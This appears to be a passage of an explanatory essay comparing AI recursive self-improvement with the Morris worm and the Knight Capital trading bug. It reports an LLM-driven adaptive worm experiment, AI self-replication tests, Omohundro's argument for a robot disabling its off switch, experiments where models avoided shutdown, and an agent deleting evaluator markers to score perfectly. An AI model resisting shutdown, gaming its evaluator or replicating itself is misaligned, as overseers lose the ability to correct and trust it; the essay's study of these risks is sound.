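OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own research. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, the writer Ramez Naam reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, which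 is hard to reconcile with a loop that is rapidly getting stronger.

Based on his distinction, Ball wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI companies, outside evaluators working at the largest ones, and public disclosure of dangerous incidents. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because the same practice helps companies monitor their models and research their safety.

But weak recursion is not necessarily slow or self-limiting. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration can sustain itself while people still do some of the research, and even a fully automated laboratory can slow down. Ball's distinction is therefore about who is in control, not how fast progress compounds. A company could stay in the weak category until its staff no longer have time to review what its models are doing.

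Eryk Salvaggio doubts that the benchmarks measure the right thing. In Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argues that recent gains come largely from reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. Coding and mathematics have many such problems, and so do the benchmarks, so training and testing favour the same skills. Models may improve quickly on them without getting better at the other things that research requires. (He also describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic. Anthropic did start the process, but it did not pay METR.)

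His example is an experiment from July 2026, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results. They did the engineering competently but did not take feedback well or recognise when an approach had failed. The papers' human authors graded the work and rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and Anthropic's internal models are newer than those in the experiment, but the failures match Anthropic's own account of where Claude falls short.

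Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post of 20 November, that publicly available models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. If the tests get easier for the models, the next assessment of Anthropic will have to rely even more on interviews and internal records.

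Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Something has to produce the signal that the evaluator relies on, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. Agents that share the same training tend to settle on the same ideas, so a closed group of them may keep repeating its own habits, like a microphone picking up its own speaker. He thinks the loop needs a source of new variety to keep improving.

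At Anthropic, much of that variety comes from people. Staff choose the goals and decide which results matter, while Claude lets them try ideas they would once have skipped. This counts as self-improvement if the "self" is the company, helped by new staff and chips from outside, but not yet if it is Claude. Computer viruses and worms have a much clearer boundary, since they can spread without further help from the people who wrote them.

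## The Morris worm: what the virus analogy gets wrong and right

Stephen Hawking made the comparison in 2017, saying "If people design computer viruses, someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself," according to a World Economic Forum article (2017). Slashdot's *Stephen Hawking* (2017), a post on a technology news site, omits "improves and" from the same sentence. The omission matters because replication produces more copies of a program, while improvement produces a better one, and either can happen without the other.

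Other writers use the analogy at more length and draw opposite conclusions from it. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the common suggestion that people could switch off a dangerous AI. It argues that nobody has ever got rid of malicious software by pulling a plug, and its first example is the Morris worm of 1988. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls computer viruses "the closest analogue to feral AIs", meaning AI systems that reproduce without human control. He finds this reassuring because decades of viruses have produced no real catastrophe.

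### Viruses and worms

Fred Cohen, then a student at the University of Southern California, gave the term "computer virus" its first formal definition in the 1980s. Cohen (1987) defined a virus as any program that infects others by altering them to contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself", after which each infected program can infect others. The computer scientist Jean-Yves Marion notes that security researchers still treat this definition as the foundation of their subject. He traces viruses back to Alan Turing's model of computing, in which a program is a kind of data, so another program can read, copy or change it.

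The definition therefore allows a virus to differ from its parent in any way. A copy that rearranges its instructions but does the same job counts as evolved, and so does a copy that works worse. Recursive self-improvement specifically requires a change that makes the next improvement easier to produce.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that runs by itself and can spread a fully working copy to other machines. A virus, by contrast, needs someone to run the program it has attached itself to. The name "worm" comes from the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox later built worms that moved between the company's computers to do useful work, without breaking into anything.

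The 1988 program was a worm by this definition. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, called it a virus because they considered its host to be the whole Internet rather than each computer. In everyday speech, "virus" covers both.

### November 1988

Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. The appeals court that upheld his conviction concluded that he wanted to show how poor computer network security was, and that he had tried to write a program that would spread widely without attracting attention. Spafford, writing before the trial, considered the motive unknown. He observed that the code contained nothing designed to destroy data, but also nothing to stop it from spreading.

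Morris wanted only one copy on each machine, since several would slow the machine down and reveal the worm, so the program checked whether a copy was already there. An administrator could have faked the sign of an existing copy to keep the worm out, so Morris had the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts to infect it in seven and a half hours. If all of them had got through and one in seven had left a copy behind, the computer would have been running about 32 copies.

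Spafford, who worked from the decompiled code, describes the rule a little differently. In his account, one copy in seven never looked for others, and a copy that was due to quit kept running for some time first. In both accounts, the copies accumulated until the machines could do little besides run them. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting for the processor, normally below 10 on such a machine, reached 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer crashed when its average reached 68.

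The overload also delayed warnings and fixes. A friend whom Morris had phoned posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 a.m., with brief instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network held it up for well over 24 hours. Some administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them, which also cut them off from the fixes. Before 6 a.m. a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had sent out a patch for one of the flaws the worm used, but that afternoon staff at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected patched machines by a different route.

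By about nine that evening, 28 hours after the release, the Purdue group had found a simple change that kept the worm from installing itself, and Berkeley had posted patches for all the flaws. Most machines were back on the network by 8 November, although analysts recorded infection attempts until early December. The essay on unplugging AI is therefore wrong about this case. People did stamp the worm out quickly, but not by disconnecting machines.

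Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure, 6,000, is a tenth of the 60,000 computers that Eichin and Rochlis give as the size of the Internet. Spafford's estimate of "less than 5%" would be fewer than 3,000, and he does not explain how anyone counted them.

### How a worm fills a network

The limit on a worm's growth is easy to write down. Let *N* be the number of machines it can infect, *I* the number it has infected so far, and *β* the number that each infected machine would infect in an hour if all the others were still free. If the worm picks its targets at random, a fraction *I*/*N* of its attempts go to machines that it already has. So

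new infections per hour = *β* × *I* × (1 − *I*/*N*)

At first *I*/*N* is close to zero, and the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. When half the machines have the worm, half its attempts are wasted. The result is the logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens:

*I*(*t*) = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*I*₀ − 1) × e^(−*βt*))

where *I*₀ is the number of infected machines at the start. Suppose a worm can infect 3,000 machines, starts on one of them and at first doubles every half hour, which makes *β* about 1.39.

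| Hours | Infected machines | New in the past hour | Infected if machines never ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 236 | 173 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,732 | 968 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 2,869 | 333 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 2,991 | 25 | 1,048,576 |

For the first four hours the worm follows the right-hand column closely, and someone watching it would have little reason to expect it to stop. Six hours later it has almost nothing left to infect. Real networks are less uniform than this, and people start patching their machines while a worm is still spreading.

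### More copies or more ability

In this example the last copy of the worm is no better at spreading than the first, so all the growth comes from the number of copies. At the start nearly every attempt to find a free machine would succeed, but by the eighth hour a copy needs about 23 attempts. Under Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement, each comparable step has to take less work than the one before, whereas each new infection takes a worm more work.

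An AI that improves its own software changes the growth rate *β*, which stays constant for a worm. Even if a worm could raise its own *β*, it would still be limited by the number of vulnerable machines, which depends on other people's software. A worm that spread twice as fast would infect those 2,869 machines in four hours instead of eight, but it could still never infect more than 3,000.

An observer can estimate roughly when a worm will stop from the number of vulnerable machines. Self-improvement has no such countable limit, except in special cases like the compiler. The difficulty of finding the next improvement usually holds it back, and that difficulty depends partly on the ability of whoever is looking. In METR's test on the NanoGPT contest, GPT-5.5 found gains in code that GPT-5 had failed to improve. Because no one can count the improvements left in AI training methods, there is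 as much reason to doubt confident predictions of an explosion as of a plateau.

### Stopping one worm and stopping a problem-solver

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that every worm until now has carried a fixed set of ways into other machines, so patching that set has been enough to stop it. Stopping the Morris worm took more than one patch, but the worm could not add new ways in. People still have to install the patches, however. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had existed for months.

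A system that solves problems can look for another route when one is blocked. Guan and colleagues tested whether a worm could do this by building one that uses a language model to work out a separate approach for each machine. The model is openly available, dates from 2025 and is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one known kind of weakness, and left it alone for a week. In 15 runs it copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, and patching any one flaw would not have stopped it. When given public information about flaws published after the model was trained, it took over machines through them in 41 of 67 attempts.

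The test network had no antivirus software or other active defences, and every machine on it was vulnerable by design. The result is therefore better evidence about whether such a worm can adapt than about how far one would spread in a real company.

The worm also did not improve itself. It adapted to each machine, but the researchers never altered the model, so a copy in the seventh generation had the same abilities as one in the first.

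### Who wants the process to continue

The victims of the Morris worm all wanted it gone. System administrators at rival universities worked through the night and shared what they found. According to Spafford, a review meeting at the National Computer Security Center attributed the worm's quick end almost entirely to this informal network of administrators, since no formal system existed.

An AI company can run a self-improvement loop without breaking into anything, because it pays for the computers, employs the staff and wants the work to go faster. It controls the machines, so switching the loop off would be technically simple, but deciding to do so is difficult. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reprints a July 2026 statement in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. They wrote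 that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this as a collective action problem. It can't be solved by a patch or by administrators who all agree on what they want to stop.

Boudry uses the difference in ownership to separate breeding from going feral. He notes that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents have descendants, much as a farmer chooses which plants to sow from. None of the agents reproduces by itself in the outside world. He still counts it as breeding when several companies or users breed AI systems for different purposes, even if some of them have bad intentions.

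Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and their tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. The experiment in which an agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers its evaluator looked for gives them some support. People had set the goal, but selection still rewarded something they did not want. However, the agent had not escaped anyone's control, and its designers found the fault by reading its code.

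How a program works doesn't determine who runs it. The Xerox worms replicated with their owners' permission, but a self-improving AI could end up outside its owner's control, which would make the comparison with a worm much closer.

### Copies as workers

The 2022 essay *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* also separates the two ideas, conceding that recursive self-improvement could cause problems but saying "it is not replication". It argues that computers can't threaten humanity's existence unless they can reproduce without human help. But AI companies already copy their models whenever they have work for them, so a model could run in a million places without replicating itself.

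Copying matters to self-improvement because each copy of a capable AI can do research. In the economists' growth model, AI labour is the number of copies multiplied by the quality of each, so a laboratory could increase its research effort by running twice as many copies of the same model. More copies of a worm add no research effort, because all they do is make further copies.

Guan and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of what extra copies of an unchanged model can achieve. Only 44% of the attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but different copies kept returning to the machines where earlier attempts had failed. By the end of a week, they had full control of 23 of the 33 machines on average, or 70%. The spread was roughly linear at first, unlike the doubling in the logistic example, and it slowed as the copies ran out of easier machines. The worm was limited by the difficulty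 of the machines as well as their number, more like an agent that has picked all the apples within its reach.

In two thirds of the failed takeovers, a small model chose a reasonable approach but wrote faulty code, which suggests that better coding would raise the limit. Guan and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as language models improve. That improvement would come from whoever trains the next model, not from the worm.

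Copies also need computers to run on. Extra copies of the Morris worm on a single machine had to share one processor, and they brought it to a halt. A laboratory with plenty of AI researchers and too few chips has the same problem. A worm can take over more machines as it spreads, but a company has to buy them.

### Software that alters itself to hide

Some malicious software does change its own code. Virus writers have long built programs that mutate as they spread, to evade antivirus software that looks for known patterns. Since 2025, security researchers have reported malware that uses language models to rewrite parts of its code. Such programs fit Cohen's phrase "possibly evolved".

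These changes are meant to evade detection. A rewritten copy looks different to a scanner, but it does the same job and is no better at rewriting itself. In the terms of the earlier survey of self-improving systems, it changes its own code but not the procedure that produces the changes. It would come closer to self-improvement if it tested its variants, kept the ones that spread best and used the results to write the next ones, though it would still be getting better only at hiding.

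The laboratory worm, too, could edit its own code once it was running on a new machine, so Guan and colleagues did not rely on its logs. They used separate programs to check each machine directly before counting it as infected. Anyone who evaluates a system that can edit itself needs the same precaution, as the experiment with the deleted markers showed.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has found that models are increasingly successful in controlled tests of the separate skills they would need to replicate themselves. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 paper in which AI systems broke into other machines to make the copies. They don't give success rates for either.

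Guan and colleagues report that once their worm had taken over a machine, it started a new copy there 88% of the time, but this was with tools the researchers had written for the purpose. Without those tools, the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install the software it needed. Most copies did not have to include the model, because they could send their queries to machines already running it. In a separate test of copying everything, including the model, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded.

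A commenter on the unplugging essay doubts that large models could spread this way, because a typical virus takes up a few megabytes or less, while the full version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, takes up 400 gigabytes. Downloading it would take about nine hours on a home connection of 100 megabits a second, but a little over five minutes between two data centres with a link a hundred times as fast. A large model's size would therefore keep it off most computers, but not off those with the specialised processors it needs to run.

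None of this shows that a model that can replicate is better at improving itself. But self-replication does remove one difference between AI systems and worms, because a person no longer has to make each copy. Müller and colleagues regard that as the step that would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

### The threshold that both share

The logistic curve does not yet account for administrators cleaning infected machines. If they clean each machine after *D* hours on average, and uninfected machines are plentiful, an infected machine infects an average of *β* × *D* others before it is cleaned. The worm spreads if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

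With the *β* of 1.39 from the example, administrators who cleaned each machine within about 43 minutes on average would stop the worm. If they took two hours, each infected machine would infect 2.8 others. They could still stop the worm by patching 64% of the vulnerable machines in advance, because only 36% of its attempts would then succeed, and each infected machine would infect about 0.36 × 2.8, or 1, other machine. Defenders only have to protect enough machines to bring this number below 1.

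This part of the analogy applies almost unchanged to self-improvement, where Burtsev's recursive reproduction number determines whether an extra gain grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. Laboratories can keep that number down without stopping research, for example by testing each new system for longer before it takes over any work.

If a worm's code doesn't change, its reproduction number falls as it runs out of machines to infect, and every patch lowers it further. An improving system's number could rise, since a better system might find improvements that the previous one could not. A measurement below 1 is therefore less reassuring about an AI laboratory than about a worm, and someone would have to repeat it for each new model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a related point about AI systems that might evolve. They find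 the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems useful, but think governance will be hard until someone turns the distinction into measurable thresholds.

Boudry expects AI systems to eventually start reproducing in the wild, by accident or because someone wants them to, and he would support banning self-replicating agents. He doubts their spread would end the world, because defenders adapt too. New computer viruses have an advantage for a while, but antivirus software catches up long before every computer is infected. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He allows one exception, a rogue AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond, but he considers it very implausible because no other kind of evolution works like that.

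Boudry's examples all involve attackers that change more slowly than the defenders, or at about the same pace. Viruses get better when their writers do, and the writers are people, like the defenders. Whether an AI could improve much faster than that depends on the same uncertain quantities as the growth model, and the long stalemate between viruses and antivirus software provides very little evidence about those quantities. The stalemate does show that defenders can live with attackers whose abilities grow no faster than their own, so Boudry's comparison is a good one if AI systems also improve no faster than the defenders.

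## Knight Capital: what the runaway-bug analogy gets wrong and right

Morris wrote his worm to spread and misjudged how fast it would. A runaway bug is a fault that makes a program repeat something its makers never wanted, often faster than they can react. One common cause is an infinite loop, a set of instructions that repeats without end because the condition for leaving it never comes true. It takes only three lines of code:

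```
bought = 0
while bought < 100:
    buy_one_share()
```

The first line sets a counter to zero, and the second repeats the third, which makes a purchase, while the counter is below 100. The programmer has forgotten a fourth line that adds one to the counter after each purchase, so the counter stays at zero and the program keeps buying until someone stops it or the money runs out.

Some endless loops are deliberate, such as the loop a web server runs while it waits for the next request. Programmers' tools catch many of the accidental ones, but a result Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no tool can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

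### 212 orders and four million trades

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital did much the same as those three lines. Knight was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, investigated and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

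Knight's order router, SMARS, filled each customer order by sending one or more smaller orders to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm as long as it stayed switched off.

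In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new scheme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked the work.

When orders for the new scheme arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent order after order to the exchanges, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

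In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. The firm lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

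From 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9.30, senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed the limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit.

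The technology team then looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused new orders to activate the old Power Peg code there too. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in its first case under a rule that makes brokers control the risks of their access to the market.

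### Repetition, failure and the off switch

Power Peg worked the same way at the end of the 45 minutes as at the start. It ran on more servers only because Knight's staff changed the software. Anyone who found the missing counter could have predicted what the program would do an hour later.

A program that improves itself is harder to predict, because each round starts from code that the previous round changed. Power Peg also fails Sunehag's criterion, since each of its orders took as much work as the last. An infinite loop repeats the same step, so it resembles a self-improving program that has stopped improving, like the compiler whose third build is identical to its second.

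Nobody at Knight wanted the trades. The fault had gone unnoticed for seven years because the code never ran, but once it did, the trouble was visible within minutes. Self-improvement, by contrast, is what the developers are trying to achieve. If a loop keeps only the changes that raise a score, the score will rise whether or not the changes are the ones the developers hoped for, as with Eurisko's rule H59.

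Stopping the fault would have cost Knight very little, since it was losing about $10 million a minute. SMARS also handled ordinary customers' orders, about 1% or more of US trading in listed shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted those too, and staff had no guidance on when to do so. But nobody needed Power Peg, whereas a company that halts a useful self-improvement loop gives up the progress the loop would have made.

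### A reason to keep running

Power Peg had no goal that switching it off would have frustrated. But in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include a system's tendencies to protect itself and its goals, acquire resources and improve itself.

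Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. An ordinary chess program compares only chess moves, so it has no reason to prevent someone from unplugging the computer. Omohundro means a system that can also consider actions in the wider world, predict their effects and choose the action that best serves its goal.

Suppose such a robot expects to win 10 games a day for 1,000 days, but there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off today before it plays. It will win 5,000 games on average if it does nothing, and 9,999 if it gives up one game to disable the switch. Its goal gives no weight to the owner's wishes, so disabling the switch is the better choice.

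Similar arithmetic gives the robot a reason to improve itself. If it spent a day rewriting its search and then won 11 games a day, it would finish with 10,989 wins instead of 10,000. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that such an improvement takes resources once but benefits the system for the rest of its life, so it is better made early. The robot would also resist a change to its goal, such as an instruction to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

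Omohundro did not think a ban on self-modification would hold. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, he said that a system with good reason to change its code would treat the ban as a problem to solve and might build a second program to do what the ban prevented. He recommended giving such systems human values along with intelligence.

The argument depends on what else the goal contains. If disobeying its owner counted as a loss of 6,000 games, the robot would expect only 3,999 from disabling the switch and would leave it alone. The philosopher David Thorstad centres his objection on this point. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that something would help an agent reach many different goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not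 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would have goals as crude as the chess robot's. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for the right moral reasons. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act, and one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cheated despite explicit instructions not to.

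In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that an owner's request to shut down a system is evidence that continuing to run may do harm, and that a system that aimed to avoid harm would take this into account.

Thorstad also examines the experiments that seem to support Omohundro. In the most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. When the models were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction brought its rate down to 2%. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to comply,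 the resistance disappeared. Thorstad notes that nothing serious was at stake and that most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from one model.

Other philosophers take a position between the two. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, but thinks it may predict little, because one often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete power.

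Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards preserving desires even when they are chosen at random. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Thorstad's objection is strong against the prediction that AI systems will try to take over the world. It is weaker against the more modest claim that a system given a task may work around an attempt to interrupt it, which is what matters for a self-improvement loop. Schlatter and colleagues observed this behaviour. Clear instructions largely prevented it, but they help only if someone thinks to include them.

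### When nothing has malfunctioned

A self-improving system can also be dangerous even when every part works as its developers intended, because people may not be able to check it fast enough. Suppose a company takes eight weeks to review each new model for safety and keeps developing the next one meanwhile. If progress doubles in speed, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, the company gets as far ahead of its reviewers in those eight weeks as it used to in sixteen. To keep the gap from growing, the reviewers would have to finish in four weeks.

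| Pace compared with before | Progress during an eight-week review, in weeks at the old pace | Review time that would keep the old gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 8 | 8 weeks |
| 1.3 times | 10.4 | 6.2 weeks |
| 2 times | 16 | 4 weeks |
| 3 times | 24 | 2.7 weeks |

The last three rows cover the range METR would find unsurprising. According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Reviewers who set their timetables in those years would still have only half the time they planned for. METR's own assessment took eleven weeks, and according to the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training at least one new model before the assessment ended.

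Larger accelerations would make the gap much wider. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If five years' progress took six months, 80 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace would happen during an eight-week review. Reviewers could narrow the gap by using AI to work faster, but they would then rely on the kind of system they were supposed to be checking.

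In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance, because criticism that comes too late is useless. His example was a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall.

People at an AI company have weeks to react, compared with minutes for Knight's staff, but they have no sudden loss to force them to act. A company that watches only for full automation of its research could miss a substantial speedup that comes earlier. METR objected in May 2026 that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report did not account for this possibility.

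Another danger is that later versions can inherit flaws in the evaluator. In one of Thorstad's examples, a simulated agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Anyone watching would notice that, but a subtler trick could survive. Suppose 1% of the changes a system proposes raise its score by cheating, and the evaluator passes cheats five times as often as honest improvements. If each new version learns from the changes that passed, and so proposes cheats as often as they occurred among those changes, the share of cheats rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% over four rounds.

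Power Peg's fault, a missing counter, stayed the same from order to order, whereas in this example the fault gets worse with each round. If the evaluator passed cheats less often than honest changes, the same process would gradually remove the cheats. Real systems do not copy their past as exactly as this example does. In the AIDE² experiment, gaming became less common on one type of task, perhaps because the system judged each rewrite on data the agent could not see.

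Competition discourages companies from pausing to look for such problems. When Anthropic's models were gaining 15 index points a year, an eight-week pause would have set the company back about 2.3 points. At 29 points a year, it would set the company back about 4.5. A company that improves faster has a greater need to pause but also loses more progress by doing so. Its rivals gain ground during the pause, while everyone shares the benefit of the extra safety.

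In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company can more easily support a joint slowdown than pause by itself just before asking investors for money, whereas Knight had no comparable reason to let Power Peg run.

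### What Knight's failure still teaches

The comparison with a bug gets several things right. Software can act faster than people can read a screen, especially one like Knight's, which fell behind in heavy trading, so limits have to take effect automatically, at the point where the software acts. Knight automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had no such control for SMARS. The equivalent for a self-improving agent would be caps on its spending, its computing power and the machines it can reach, written into code the agent can't edit, like the part of Eurisko that Lenat protected.

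Old code can misfire in a self-improving system too. A program that rewrites itself for hundreds of rounds may accumulate functions that no person has read, and a later round could reuse a setting that still activates one of them. Going back to an earlier version isn't always safe either. Knight's staff restored the old code on seven servers, but incoming orders were already using the flag in its new sense, so the old code misread them.

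Knight had also learned too little from an earlier failure. In October 2011 a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others could also send faulty orders. An AI developer who removes a cheat but leaves the evaluator that rewarded it would make the same mistake. The cheat is much like a bug, because nobody wanted the agent that deleted its markers, and its designers lost nothing useful by rejecting it.

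However, a dependable off switch may make a system perform worse. Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid games to be neutral about how long they keep running, which removes one motive for resisting shutdown. Thorstad describes a game with two coins that lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button to have time to collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average, and the loss grows with the number of coins it could reach with the extra moves. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely a system is to resist shutdown, which Omohundro and Thorstad disagree about.

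### Loops that stop by themselves

Sceptics reply that today's self-improvement loops do not run away. Power Peg could have kept trading for as long as Knight had money and credit, but a self-improving agent stops changing once none of its proposals pass its tests, much as a worm stops spreading when it runs out of machines to infect. Gains by agents built around a fixed model have mostly tapered off, which supports the sceptics. Leaving such a loop running would most likely result in a large computing bill.

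Some people also expect overall AI progress to slow. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing, because companies can multiply a small budget quickly but not a large one. METR's November assessment found no sign of such a slowdown at Anthropic yet.

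A loop that has stopped can also start again when developers install a stronger model. If companies reviewed each agent only while its loop was idle, they would have less time for each review as the time between new models shrank.
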